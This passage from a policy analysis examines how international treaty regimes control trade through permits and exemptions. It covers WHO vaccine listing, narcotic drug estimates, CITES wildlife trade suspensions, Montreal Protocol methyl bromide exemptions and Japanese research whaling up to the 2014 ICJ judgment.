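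The emergency procedure has changed little, and in June 2026 WHO was still using the version from August 2022. In June 2026 WHO (2026) also published a draft revision of its ordinary procedure for vaccines, under which it would rely more on the regulators it has listed as performing well. The draft adds a fast track for outbreaks and acute shortages that would let WHO review a vaccine at the same time as the national regulator. But the fast track would not cover novel vaccines, so WHO would presumably still need emergency listing for the first vaccines against a new disease.

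### What speed cost in evidence

When SAGE's working group assessed Sinopharm's vaccine, researchers had followed half of the trial's participants for less than 112 days, so they could not yet know how long protection would last. The March 2022 update of WHO's *Interim recommendations for use of the inactivated COVID-19 vaccine BIBP* (2021) reports that efficacy against symptomatic disease fell from 70% at 60 days to 57% at 240 days. By then WHO was recommending a booster for older people, health workers and people with other illnesses, four to six months after the first two doses.

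The risk of using Sinopharm's vaccine in older people seems to have been worth taking. Data from Argentina suggested that two doses were 84% effective at preventing death from COVID-19 in people aged 60 and over. In longer follow-up of the original trial, efficacy against symptomatic disease in this age group was estimated at 80%, but the confidence interval ran from 5% to 98%. The most useful evidence therefore came from countries where older people had already taken the vaccine, before anyone could measure the risk well.

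WHO protected the credibility of its listings by publishing how weak some of the evidence was. A health ministry could read that confidence in Sinopharm's safety data for older people was "very low" and offer them another vaccine if it had one. WHO's willingness to act after a listing also mattered. It had to return to Bharat Biotech because an inspection in 2021, however thorough, could not have found changes that the company made later.

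## Trade permits for narcotic drugs and endangered species

Two treaty systems leave trade permits for narcotic drugs and endangered species to national governments, because no international body could examine every shipment of morphine or reptile skins the way WHO examined a few dozen COVID-19 vaccines. For narcotic drugs, the International Narcotics Control Board checks that each country's supply stays within its medical needs. Under CITES, the 1973 wildlife trade convention, governments jointly decide which species need permits, and they can call on each other to stop trading with a country that handles its permits badly.

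### How governments came to limit the drug trade

United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, a legal history, counts nine narrower agreements on narcotic drugs before the present treaty of 1961. Two of them supplied most of its control procedures. Under the 1925 International Opium Convention, an exporting country could release drugs only after the importing country certified that it approved the purchase. But governments could approve any amount, and factories could make far more than doctors needed. The 1931 convention therefore required governments to estimate their needs in advance and limited manufacture to those estimates.

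The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961) combined these controls in one system. Member countries must limit the production, trade and use of the listed drugs to medical and scientific purposes. The International Narcotics Control Board, whose 13 members serve in a personal capacity, monitors the total quantities.

### The yearly ceiling on supply

Each government estimates how much of each drug its country will need in the coming year. The Board can ask for an explanation, and then it confirms the estimate. If the Board and the government cannot agree, the Board may publish its own figure. If a government sends no estimate, the Board sets one itself as far as it can, even for a country outside the treaty. Exporters in member countries have to respect the Board's figure, so a country cannot escape the limit by keeping silent or refusing to join.

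Article 21 of the Convention turns the estimates into a ceiling on what a country may make and import together. Suppose that a country needs morphine for the following uses:

| Use | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Patients | 100 |
| Making other drugs | 20 |
| Export | 30 |
| Adding to stocks | 10 |
| Most it may make and import | 160 |
| Made at home | 90 |
| Most it may import | 70 |

The ceiling depends on what the country uses, up to its estimate. If patients take only 80 kilograms, the total falls to 140 and the country should import only 50. Now suppose patients use the full 100, but the country imports 85 kilograms instead of 70. If the extra 15 is still in its warehouses at the end of the year, the country must make or import 15 less the next year.

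The Board may also notify other governments during the year if export records show that a country has received more of a drug than its estimates allow. Treaty members must then stop exporting that drug to the country for the rest of the year, unless the country files a higher estimate or the exporting government considers a shipment essential for treating the sick.

### Two governments for every shipment

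A hospital supplier in Kenya that wants to buy morphine from a British manufacturer has to go through these steps:

1. The supplier gets an import authorisation from Kenya's government for a stated quantity of the drug.
2. The manufacturer shows this document to the British government, which checks that the shipment fits within Kenya's estimate and issues an export authorisation.
3. One copy of the export authorisation travels with the drugs, and the British government sends another to Kenya's.
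4. After the drugs arrive, Kenya's government returns the authorisation with a note of how much it received.

If the document never comes back, the British government knows that a shipment may have gone missing. A smuggler with a forged import authorisation could also be caught if the two governments compare their records. Governments can now do this electronically through I2ES, which United Nations in Ukraine says removes the need for paper documents.

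The matching works less well for drugs that a country makes for itself. An exporting government can compare a shipment with the importing country's published estimates, but it may not learn how much that country has made at home until the annual statistics come out.

### How much leaks out

The Board believes the system works. In its report for 2025, it described the diversion of legally produced narcotic drugs into illegal markets as "very low", according to UN News (2026). The Board runs the system it is judging, but it has figures from both ends of each shipment, so a large gap between reported exports and imports would be hard to hide for long.

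Low diversion is still weaker evidence than it looks. Traffickers can get heroin from illegal poppy fields and fentanyl from illegal laboratories, so they have less reason to steal from the legal trade. The Board also counts a drug as medical once it reaches a patient with a prescription. In the United States, doctors' overprescribing of opioid painkillers contributed to an epidemic of addiction from the late 1990s, and most of those pills had entered the market legally.

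In March 2025, governments used another of the Board's online systems, which gives advance notice of exports, to stop three tons of a chemical that criminals could have turned into an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl, according to United Nations in Ukraine. Governments had brought the chemical under a separate treaty, the 1988 drug trafficking convention, only three months before. Without that listing, the exporting country might have had no reason to send a notice.

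### The Board's strongest sanction

Under article 14, the Board can open consultations with a government whose failures seriously endanger the aims of the Convention. If the government does not explain itself or correct the problem, the Board can report it to the other members and the UN. As a last step, it can recommend that members stop exporting drugs to the country, importing drugs from it, or both. The country can take the matter to the UN's Economic and Social Council.

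The Board has used this article sparingly and prefers to deal with governments in confidence. The best-known case is Afghanistan, which it took up in 2000. An embargo on legal drugs would have done little to curb the Afghan opium trade, because nobody was importing that opium legally, and it could have deprived Afghan hospitals of painkillers. The sanction suits a country that lets legal drugs be diverted to the illegal market, but patients there may also need those drugs.

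Oddly, the routine control is stricter than the sanction. Members must stop exporting to a country once notified that it has exceeded its limit, whereas an embargo under article 14 is only a recommendation. The routine control is also easier to justify, because it depends on arithmetic, expires at the end of the year, and doesn't require the Board to accuse anyone of bad faith.

### Patients without pain relief

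The Convention's preamble calls narcotic drugs "indispensable for the relief of pain" and says countries must make adequate provision for them. Critics argue that the controls have made governments and doctors so wary of diversion that many patients die in pain. A country where few doctors prescribe morphine tends to base next year's estimate on this year's low use. If it asks for 1 kilogram when its patients could benefit from 20, the Board may well confirm the 1 kilogram, and exporters will then treat that as the limit.

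The Board usually replies that the Convention is not to blame, because a government can raise its estimate at any time during the year. It says the main obstacles are poor training, fear of addiction, lack of money and national rules stricter than the treaty requires. INCB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) acknowledges that access to affordable pain relief remains very unequal.

The Board is right that the ceiling rarely stops a determined health ministry from buying morphine. But under the treaty, a country that imports too much soon faces a ban on further shipments, while importing too little has no comparable consequence. A cautious official can therefore protect themselves by keeping the estimate low, and the patients who go without morphine are unlikely to know that the estimate exists.

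### Three lists of species

CITES has no yearly limit on a country's total trade. It starts from lists. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025), its 185 members regulate trade in over 40,900 species, most of them plants, through three appendices:

- Appendix I is for species threatened with extinction. Commercial trade is banned, and other trade, such as for research, needs both an import permit and an export permit.
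- Appendix II is for species that trade could endanger if nobody controlled it. Trade needs an export permit, but the treaty does not require an import permit.
- Appendix III is for species that one country protects and wants other countries' help with.

Adding a species to either of the first two appendices takes a two-thirds vote. At the conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025, governments added 77 species to the appendices.

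Each member appoints a Management Authority, which issues permits, and a Scientific Authority, which advises it and has to find that the export will not harm the survival of the species. This non-detriment finding has to account for everything that reduces the population, including losses unrelated to exports. For example, if a population can lose 500 animals a year without shrinking and local hunters already take 400, exporting a full quota of 300 will make the population shrink.

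The treaty therefore places the heaviest duties on the exporting country, which also earns money from the sale. Trade in morphine needs advance approval from a second government, but trade in most listed species does not. Members may adopt stricter rules, though, and some importing countries require an import permit or make their own scientific finding. A member can also enter a reservation on a species, which lets it trade in that species as a non-member would.

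### From a doubtful finding to a suspension

CITES checks exporting countries' scientific findings afterwards, through the Review of Significant Trade. Its experts search trade records for exports that seem too large for the species to sustain, and ask the exporting country how it reached its finding. If the answer is unsatisfactory, they recommend changes, such as a lower quota or a population survey, and set deadlines. If the country misses them, the Standing Committee, a group of governments that runs CITES between conferences, can recommend that all members suspend trade in that species with that country.

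The Committee can also recommend suspending a country's trade in all listed species. It does this mainly when a country lacks adequate laws to carry out the treaty, has failed to send annual reports for three years without a good reason, or has ignored earlier warnings. In January 2016 it suspended commercial trade with Angola, Laos and Nigeria for not reporting on their plans against ivory smuggling, according to tralac's *CITES meeting takes bold decisions in fight against illicit wildlife trafficking*.

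These powers have a thin legal basis. John Scanlon, a former head of the CITES Secretariat, has pointed out that the Convention contains no compliance mechanism. Article XIII lets the Secretariat raise a problem with a country and the conference of members make recommendations. Any inquiry inside the country needs that country's permission. At Samarkand the United States proposed amending the compliance rules to reflect that the Standing Committee's recommendations are not binding.

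A recommendation matters only because importing countries act on it. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2008) told traders that it considered commercial permits from suspended countries invalid and would turn back the shipments. An exporter in one of those countries could no longer sell listed species to American buyers, even with a genuine permit from its own government. The Service also stopped commercial exports of listed species to those countries.

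### How long suspensions last

METI, Japan's trade ministry, publishes a translated copy of the suspension list. On 18 November 2025 it covered 34 countries. Most of them had lost trade only in certain species, but 11 had lost all trade, or all commercial trade, in every listed species:

| Country | Reason | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Djibouti | Inadequate laws, later also missing reports | April 2004 |
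| Somalia | Inadequate laws | July 2004 |
| Afghanistan | Missing reports | May 2013 |
| Guinea | Poor compliance and enforcement | May 2013 |
| Liberia | Inadequate laws | March 2016 |
| Grenada | Missing reports | March 2016 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | Inadequate laws | May 2022 |
| Dominica | Inadequate laws | January 2024 |
| Libya | Inadequate laws | January 2024 |
| Oman | Inadequate laws | January 2024 |
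| Comoros | Inadequate laws | May 2025 |

The median suspension in this table had lasted more than nine and a half years. That exaggerates how slowly countries respond, because those that comply quickly soon drop off the list. Angola was on the list in February 2024 for failures in its ivory plan (METI, 2024) but had left it by November 2025. Oman left in May 2026, a little over two years after its suspension began, when it adopted a further law (CITES, *Withdrawal of a recommendation to suspend trade*, 2026).

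Somalia and Djibouti have stayed on the suspension list longest. They probably have few legal wildlife exports to lose, and Somalia has also had a civil war. A suspension can persuade a working government to pass a law it has neglected, but it does not supply the staff a weak government needs to write and enforce one.

Some countries have also returned to the list after doing just enough to leave it. In December 2008 the Fish and Wildlife Service announced that Liberia's suspension was over because Liberia had submitted draft legislation. Liberia evidently never enacted it, since the Committee suspended its trade again in 2016 for lacking a law, and it was still on the list nearly ten years later. Guinea-Bissau left the list in 2008 by submitting a plan for legislation, and the Committee suspended it again at the same 2016 meeting. Angola's suspension in 2024 was also its second over ivory.

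Mexico's case has a similar weakness. Reuters reported that the Secretariat recommended suspending all of Mexico's commercial trade in listed species because the country's plan to protect the totoaba was inadequate. The totoaba is a large fish whose bladder sells for high prices in Asia, and the nets used to catch it illegally have nearly wiped out the vaquita, the world's smallest porpoise. Mexico was off the suspension list by November 2025, but governments at Samarkand were still asking it to meet all the milestones in its plan. CITES can easily check that a country has filed a better plan, but it is harder to establish from Geneva whether fishermen have stopped using the nets.

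Suspensions for single species can last even longer. Trade in vasa parrots from Madagascar and two birdwing butterflies from the Solomon Islands has been suspended since January 1995. If the aim was to get the two countries to produce good scientific findings and resume trade, these suspensions have failed, but they may still have protected the animals. The Committee can also try to stop trade from moving to nearby countries. It suspended trade in African rosewood from Nigeria in 2018 and from seven other African countries in 2022, which presumably made it harder to pass off one country's logs as another's.

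The list is also sometimes inaccurate. The Committee lifted a group of suspensions in August 2011, but according to CITES documents, a notice the Secretariat sent to governments three years later still did not reflect this. An importing country that relied on the notice could have refused legal goods.

Most countries with weak laws are never suspended. At Samarkand, governments noted that about a third of members, roughly 60 countries, had not taken appropriate measures to carry out the treaty, but only eight were then under suspension for that reason. Some of the others may have been making progress, but a country can evidently fall short for years and keep trading.

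### Cambodia's monkeys

Laboratories use long-tailed macaques to test drugs and vaccines, and demand rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. The species is on CITES Appendix II. Cambodia exports macaques that it describes as captive-bred. Captive-bred macaques are easier to export legally than wild ones because selling them should not reduce the wild population. After a five-year investigation, American prosecutors indicted Cambodian officials in 2022 over an alleged scheme to sell wild monkeys as captive-bred.

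Mongabay's *CITES Secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade* (2025) reported that the Secretariat found the number of births at five of Cambodia's six registered farms too high to be biologically plausible. The Secretariat recommended a suspension, but the Standing Committee did not adopt one. Rise for Animals' *CITES sides with industry* repeated a claim that importing countries were largely responsible for blocking it. Rise for Animals is a campaign group and hardly neutral, but importing countries did have an obvious reason to oppose the suspension.

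Cambodia received six recommendations in November 2025. By October 2026, the CITES Secretariat had not seen enough evidence that Cambodia had fully carried out any of them, according to *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade* (Flynn, 2026). When the Secretariat asked for copies of all export permits, Cambodia sent five samples. Officials were supposed to destroy each monkey's numbered neck tag after export so that nobody could reuse it on a wild animal, but Cambodia could not show what happened to the tags. It had also planned to use microchips in 2026, but postponed this until 2028.

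Farms were still taking wild macaques as breeding stock, and Cambodia had not surveyed the wild population to check whether it could sustain the loss. Its officials seemed to believe that monkeys caught in public places did not count as wild, although the Secretariat had explained several times that they did. The Secretariat concluded that it could not "confirm or rule out" fraud or corruption. A spokesman for Cambodia's agriculture ministry told Flynn that "unproven claims do not constitute fact" and that the ministry was cooperating with CITES.

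The Standing Committee was due to consider Cambodia's progress in Geneva on 2–6 November 2026, along with captive-bred animals, ivory plans and electronic permits (Geneva Environment Network, *81st Meeting of the CITES Standing Committee*). After the meeting, ATC News' *CITES strengthens wildlife trade controls, anti-trafficking measures at Geneva meeting* (2026) reported decisions on trade regulation and enforcement but named no suspensions.

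### Forged permits and false ones

Forged permits are the simpler problem, because an importing country can ask the authority named on a permit whether it issued it. The Secretariat can help verify permits. When the Committee suspended exports of grey parrots from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it exempted 1,600 birds from 2016 that were ready for export, provided the Secretariat confirmed that their permits were genuine.

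Electronic permits should make forgery harder still. At Samarkand, governments asked the Secretariat, if it could find the money, to study a central hub for exchanging permit data. Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Russia insisted that any hub should be voluntary. A voluntary hub would help honest countries most, and a forger could still forge permits in the name of a country that had not joined.

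But no electronic system can detect a false statement on a genuine permit. If a Cambodian official certifies that a wild monkey was born on a farm, the permit will pass every check of its signature and serial number. CITES has also questioned Laos and China about live elephants sent from Laos to China between 2010 and 2018, including the use of the captive-bred code on their permits. Since March 2025 the Committee has recommended suspending trade with Laos in all listed animals.

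WHO had the same problem with false laboratory data, and it sent inspectors to compare the files with the original records. The CITES Secretariat needs a country's consent for such inspections and has little money for them. Its 2026 programme has a budget of about $6.6 million. In February 2025 the Standing Committee met for six days, a day longer than usual, and still had to put off eight substantial items.

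Importing countries can make their own checks, but exporters resent the delay. At the Samarkand conference, Cameroon wanted to amend the permit rules to reduce it. The United States, supported by the EU and others, objected that an export permit does not guarantee that the goods are legal. The conference settled for recommending that countries with stricter rules apply them promptly.

### Why buyers' refusal gives a permit its force

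An exporter in a country where officials ignore smuggling has little reason to get a permit unless buyers' governments refuse goods without one. The exporter then has to satisfy officials whom its own government does not control. This is the general argument for enforcing an agreement through trading partners, and it is strongest when the participating countries make up most of the market.

Suppose a country earns $10 million a year from exporting a listed species, and proper inspections would cost it $2 million a year. If countries that buy 90% of the exports honour a trade suspension, the exporting country loses $9 million a year and does better to pay for inspections. If the countries that honour it buy only 10%, the exporting country loses $1 million a year and does better not to pay for them. The loss is also smaller if traders can reroute the goods through a country with weaker checks.

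Importing countries also find it easier to refuse when they act together. A country that bans Cambodian monkeys alone may only divert the supply to laboratories elsewhere. If all the main buyers stop at once, none gains an advantage over the others. A joint suspension is still less stable than an agreement between two satellite operators, who would ruin their own signals by breaking it. An importing country that quietly ignores a suspension gets the goods, perhaps at a lower price because other buyers have left.

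Trade in narcotic drugs is easier to control than trade in endangered species. An importing government has good reason to keep surplus morphine out, since its own citizens could become addicted. When a country imports wild monkeys, its drug companies benefit, while most of the damage happens in another country's forests. Morphine also comes from a fairly small number of licensed manufacturers, so a few exporting governments can stop most of the legal supply. Export controls on AI chips and the ozone treaty's limits on trade with non-members also depend on how many suppliers cooperate.

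### What happens inside the border

CITES does not cover domestic trade or use, such as a hunter selling meat from a listed animal at a local market or a carpenter using a listed tree from a nearby forest. A suspension may even push some goods onto the domestic market. How much this matters depends on the species. Stopping exports could remove most of the pressure on a parrot that foreign collectors want, but it would do little for an animal hunted mainly for local food.

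The drug treaty's rules also apply to production within a country. *Manufacture and Importation of Drugs*, a chapter in a book on drug control law, explains that only licensed companies and state enterprises may make the drugs, and that the premises need a licence too. The yearly ceiling covers both domestic production and imports. But the Board depends on governments to report what their factories make, and illegal producers don't report their output. A government that wanted to hide a factory would also not have to get past foreign customs officers.

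Both systems therefore put less pressure on a country that can make what it wants. In the morphine example, a ban on exports to the country could empty its hospitals' pharmacies within months if it made no morphine, but would have no effect if it made all 160 kilograms itself without imported opium.

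## Exemptions from bans on ozone-depleting substances and whaling

The drug and wildlife treaties let most trade go ahead if governments issue the right papers. The Montreal Protocol and the whaling convention instead start from a ban and allow exceptions. Members of the Montreal Protocol decide together, usually a year at a time, how much of a banned chemical each country may still make or import. Under the whaling convention, a government that wants whales killed for research issues the permit itself.

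Exemptions for methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, fell from about 16,000 tonnes in 2005 to zero in 2026. But Japan's research whalers, who first went to the Antarctic in 1987, were still killing hundreds of whales a year there when Japan decided to leave the whaling convention in 2018.

### Essential uses and critical uses

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 sets dates by which countries must stop producing and consuming chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developed countries had to give up halons, used in fire extinguishers, by 1994 and most uses of CFCs by 1996. Governments expected that some users would not be ready, so in 1992 they agreed on a test for "essential" uses, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*. In 1997 they added a looser test, set out in the Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, for "critical" uses of methyl bromide, which farmers inject into soil before planting to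 kill pests, weeds and diseases.

| | Essential use (1992) | Critical use (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society | Going without would cause "a significant market disruption" |
| Alternatives | No feasible alternative that is acceptable for the environment and health | The same, but the alternative must also suit the crop and local circumstances |
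| Before any new production | The country has minimised use and emissions, and existing stocks are not enough | The same, plus an effort to develop alternatives and get them approved |

Strawberry growers who used methyl bromide would have had little chance under the first test, because few people would call strawberries necessary for the functioning of society. The second test also leaves more to the applicant, since a use counts as critical only if the government requesting the exemption "determines" that it meets the conditions. The treaty's experts review the claim about alternatives, but the decision does not task them with judging whether a market would suffer.

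The essential-use test could be strict. In 1993 governments allowed no new halon production for the following year, because users could recycle halon from old equipment. They were more generous with asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to spray the drug into the lungs. Patients needed the inhalers, and most companies had no proven substitute in 1996, so exemptions at first ran to thousands of tonnes a year. As companies brought out inhalers with other propellants, the case for these exemptions weakened, and they had ended by 2016.

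### From a nomination to a decision

Canada made the last request for a critical use, called a nomination, early in 2024. It asked for 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide to use in 2025 at a nursery on Prince Edward Island that grows strawberry runners, the young plants that fruit farms buy. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the expert group that advises the Protocol's members, describes the nomination's progress in its *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

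1. The Canadian government sent the nomination to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. It argued that the province's groundwater rules blocked the other fumigants and that growing the plants without soil would cost too much to scale up.
2. TEAP's methyl bromide committee met in Vietnam from 11 to 14 March and put questions to Canada. It had to reach its recommendation by consensus.
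3. In May the committee provisionally recommended the full amount, which was 26% less than Canada's exemption for 2024. Governments could discuss this at a working meeting before the final report in August.
4. The annual meeting of the Protocol's members permitted 2.85 tonnes, minus any available stocks. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, Canada had promised not to ask for an exemption for 2026.

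The committee can also recommend a smaller amount or nothing, or say that it needs more information to assess a nomination. Its advice does not bind the members. In 2022 Canada asked to depart from the committee's recommendation because of the cost to a single producer of switching to growing without soil. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXIV/9* records that the members permitted 4.65 tonnes, a little less than the 5.017 Canada had sought. The committee had presumably recommended a larger cut.

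If the members cannot agree on an exemption, the ban applies. A country that wants to keep using methyl bromide must therefore persuade the other members each time its exemption expires. At the Seabed Authority, by contrast, a recommended plan of work counts as approved if the Council takes no decision in time.

As one small exception, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a government use up to 20 tonnes in an emergency after simply notifying the Secretariat. The members review the use at their next meeting and can change the limit. The whaling convention takes a similar approach but sets no ceiling.

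### The American requests

The exemption system faced its hardest test before the ban on methyl bromide began. Developed countries had to stop using the chemical, apart from exempted uses, on 1 January 2005. For that year they submitted more than 140 nominations for exemptions, totalling 18,704 tonnes, and the United States accounted for 57% of that amount.

From 2003 until the ban, developed countries were allowed only 30% of what they had used in 1991. The United States asked for an exemption larger than that, so its consumption could have risen in the year it was supposed to end. American officials argued that many growers had no workable alternative. Other governments, led by the European Union, feared that such a large exemption would make the ban meaningless.

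The annual meeting in Nairobi in November 2003 ended without an agreement, so governments had to hold a special meeting in Montreal the following March, the first in the treaty's history. They compromised by letting American growers use 8,942 tonnes, or 35% of the 1991 level, but limited new production and imports to 30%, so the rest had to come from stocks. Governments approved a further amount later that year, which brought the American total to 9,553 tonnes.

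For later requests, the special meeting also required each applicant to submit a national plan for phasing out its critical uses, explain how it had judged the cost of alternatives, and account for its stocks. Governments described exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations" and told applicants to avoid any increase.

This table, in tonnes, uses TEAP's figures for developed countries:

| Year of use | All requests | All exemptions | US requests | US exemptions |
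|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 10,754 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 6,415 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,388 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 | 442 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 235 | 235 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |

Over the whole period, developed countries received about 86% of the tonnage they requested, and the United States received 69% of the total granted to developed countries. Exemptions fell to 270 tonnes in 2016 because governments kept asking for less, not only because other members cut their requests. If each country had asked each year for what it had received the year before, and the other members had always cut that by 14%, exemptions would still have been about 3,000 tonnes in 2016.

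The yearly exemption procedure gave governments some reason to phase out methyl bromide. The committee used a country's latest exemption as the starting point for its next request, so a government could not easily reverse a cut. The government also had to explain publicly each year why its farmers still needed a chemical that farmers elsewhere had given up. The European Union's exemptions fell from 4,393 tonnes in 2005 to none in 2009. American strawberry growers still had an exemption for 232 tonnes in 2016, the last year they received one.

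The weakest part of the system was its treatment of stocks. The test allows new production only if stocks are insufficient. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the entire exemption for the next year, yet the members still let the United States produce or import thousands of tonnes. TEAP has pointed out that stocks are privately owned and that their owners may not make them available for critical uses. This could leave some growers unable to buy from the stocks, but the country had not run out.

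The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued over the amount of new production. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled against it, treating the members' decisions as political commitments that American courts could not enforce as law. The United States nevertheless stayed within its limit. In 2005 its growers used 7,170 tonnes under the exemption, a quarter less than allowed.

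Developing countries had until 2015 to stop. The members were stricter with them in the first year, granting 333 of the 505 tonnes requested. Argentina got only 55% of its request. South Africa received the group's last exemption, 19 tonnes for fumigating buildings in 2023, and promised not to apply again.

### No more requests, but thousands of tonnes

No country applied for a critical-use exemption for methyl bromide in 2026, according to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026), which describes the phase-out of these uses as complete. In June 2025, Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting (*Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?*, 2025). In November 2026, the Protocol's members decided that the methyl bromide committee need report only every two years unless they ask for more reports (Ozone Secretariat).

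The world still uses about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year to kill pests in traded goods. The Montreal Protocol exempts these "quarantine and pre-shipment" treatments automatically, so nobody has to apply for an exemption, renew it each year or show that alternatives are unavailable. The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates that emissions from these treatments are about as large as those the critical-use process eliminated.

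Some of this use is hard to replace because an importing country may insist on methyl bromide to keep out a particular pest, and some of these treatments will probably continue for a long time. Pre-shipment treatments are harder to defend, since TEAP lists several alternatives that work at least as well and are safer. It has suggested that governments limit the exemption to quarantine. Critical uses involve the same chemical and fall under the same treaty, so the contrast with them is some evidence that making users justify their use every year matters.

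Essential-use requests may also return. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires, and TEAP expects recycled supplies to run out around 2035, give or take four years. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), governments expressed concern about the uncertain supply. If airlines need new halon, the existing procedure may not suit them, because each government has to state how much its own country needs, but an aircraft's extinguishers can be refilled in many countries. TEAP has asked governments to consider whether to change the procedure.

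### Why countries kept to the limits

The most important reason was that growers had alternatives to methyl bromide. They could use other fumigants, heat the soil with steam, graft crops onto resistant roots or grow them without soil. Once one of these worked at a tolerable cost, a grower lost little by switching. The exemption test probably sped up the switch by making governments fund research and approve substitutes, but it could not have created a substitute where none was possible.

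In 1990 the members also set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of complying for developing countries. By the 2015 deadline these countries had replaced 91.5% of the methyl bromide uses the treaty controls. TEAP attributes this largely to projects paid for by the Fund, other governments and the countries themselves.

The Fund's next budget looks tight. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years. TEAP initially estimated the need at between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026). The money is for other chemicals, mainly refrigerants, so the tight budget does not threaten the methyl bromide phase-out, but it could make the next phase-outs harder.

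Trade limits made it costly to stay outside the treaty. Members may not trade controlled chemicals with non-members, and in 1997 they extended this rule to methyl bromide (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). A country that refused to join could lose its foreign suppliers and customers. But it could keep trading if it followed the same controls and supplied data to prove it, according to the Global Atmosphere Division's official note on the 1992 meeting. The Protocol now has 198 members, so a company has almost nowhere to move its production to escape the rules.

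These trade limits do not directly address members that exceed their exemptions. A separate committee of ten governments examines such cases and recommends a response, under a procedure that members adopted in 1992 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026)). The committee can act only on breaches it knows about, and scientists have since traced large emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, to production that nobody had reported.

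### Permits that governments give themselves

Governments signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946 to conserve whales so that the industry would have enough to catch. The International Whaling Commission, in which each member has one vote, sets catch limits. In 1982 it voted to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season, a decision known as the moratorium.

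Article VIII of the convention lets a government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions as it "thinks fit". Whales killed under such a permit are exempt from the rest of the convention, including the moratorium. The article also requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so selling the meat is not in itself a breach.

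Before issuing a permit, a government must send its proposal to the Commission in time for the Scientific Committee to review it and comment. The Committee can call the research unnecessary or badly designed, but neither it nor the Commission can refuse the permit. Taking away governments' power to issue these permits would require amending the convention, which they would have to agree to.

A member government can also exempt itself from a new catch limit by objecting within the allotted time. Norway objected to the moratorium and still hunts minke whales commercially under limits it sets itself. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to cut Japan's access to fish in American waters. Japan's last commercial whaling season in the Antarctic was 1986/87, and its research whaling there began the next season.

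### Japan's Antarctic programmes

Japan ran three research programmes in the Antarctic, called JARPA, JARPA II and NEWREP-A. In all three, it mainly caught Antarctic minke whales, one of the smaller and more numerous species.

| Programme | Seasons | Planned catch per year | Actual catch in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA | 1987/88 to 2004/05 | 300 minke, later 400, give or take 10% | More than 6,700 minke |
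| JARPA II | 2005/06 to 2013/14 | 850 minke, give or take 10%, plus 50 fin and 50 humpback | About 3,900 minke, 18 fin, no humpback |
| NEWREP-A | 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 333 minke | 1,332 minke |

JARPA II caught 853 minke whales in its first season but then fell far short of its targets, catching 170 in 2010/11 and 103 in 2012/13. Sea Shepherd activists harassed the ships, and a fire broke out on the factory ship in 2007. Japan also held off killing humpbacks after other governments protested.

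Japan had a serious case for its research. The Commission had adopted the moratorium partly because scientists were unsure how many whales there were, and had promised to review it by 1990. Japan said it was collecting the information the review would need. Scientists can tell a whale's age, for instance, by counting the layers of wax in its ear, but only after the whale is dead. By the early 1990s the Scientific Committee had developed a cautious method for setting catch limits, but the Commission would not use it to allow commercial whaling. The Committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest in 1993. In Japan's view, its opponents now wanted whaling to end whether or not it was sustainable.

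Critics answered that setting a catch limit did not require killing hundreds of whales a year indefinitely. They saw the programmes as disguised commercial whaling, since the meat was sold and the catch stayed large whatever the research found. In 2005 the Commission voted 30 to 27 to urge Japan to withdraw its plan for JARPA II or revise it to avoid killing whales, but Japan went ahead, as article VIII allowed.

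### The 2014 judgment

In 2010 Australia sued Japan over JARPA II at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. Japan argued that article VIII left the decision to the government issuing the permit. On 31 March 2014 the Court disagreed by 12 votes to 4. It held that a government has some discretion but that a permit is not "for purposes of scientific research" merely because the government says so.

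The Court avoided ruling on what counts as good science or on Japan's hidden motives. It asked whether the programme's design and the way Japan carried it out were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. Those aims included monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem and modelling how whale species compete for food. The Court accepted that JARPA II could broadly be called scientific research and that some of the data required dead whales. Its objections were more specific:

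- Japan produced no evidence that it had studied whether methods that do not kill whales, such as taking small skin samples, could replace some of the catch.
- The minke target had roughly doubled since JARPA, although the two programmes' research overlapped considerably.
- Japan calculated the minke sample for a six-year study but the fin and humpback samples for a 12-year one, without a convincing reason.
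- The programme was meant to compare species, yet it carried on unchanged with no humpbacks and hardly any fin whales.
- Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on JARPA II's whales, and those used data from nine animals.

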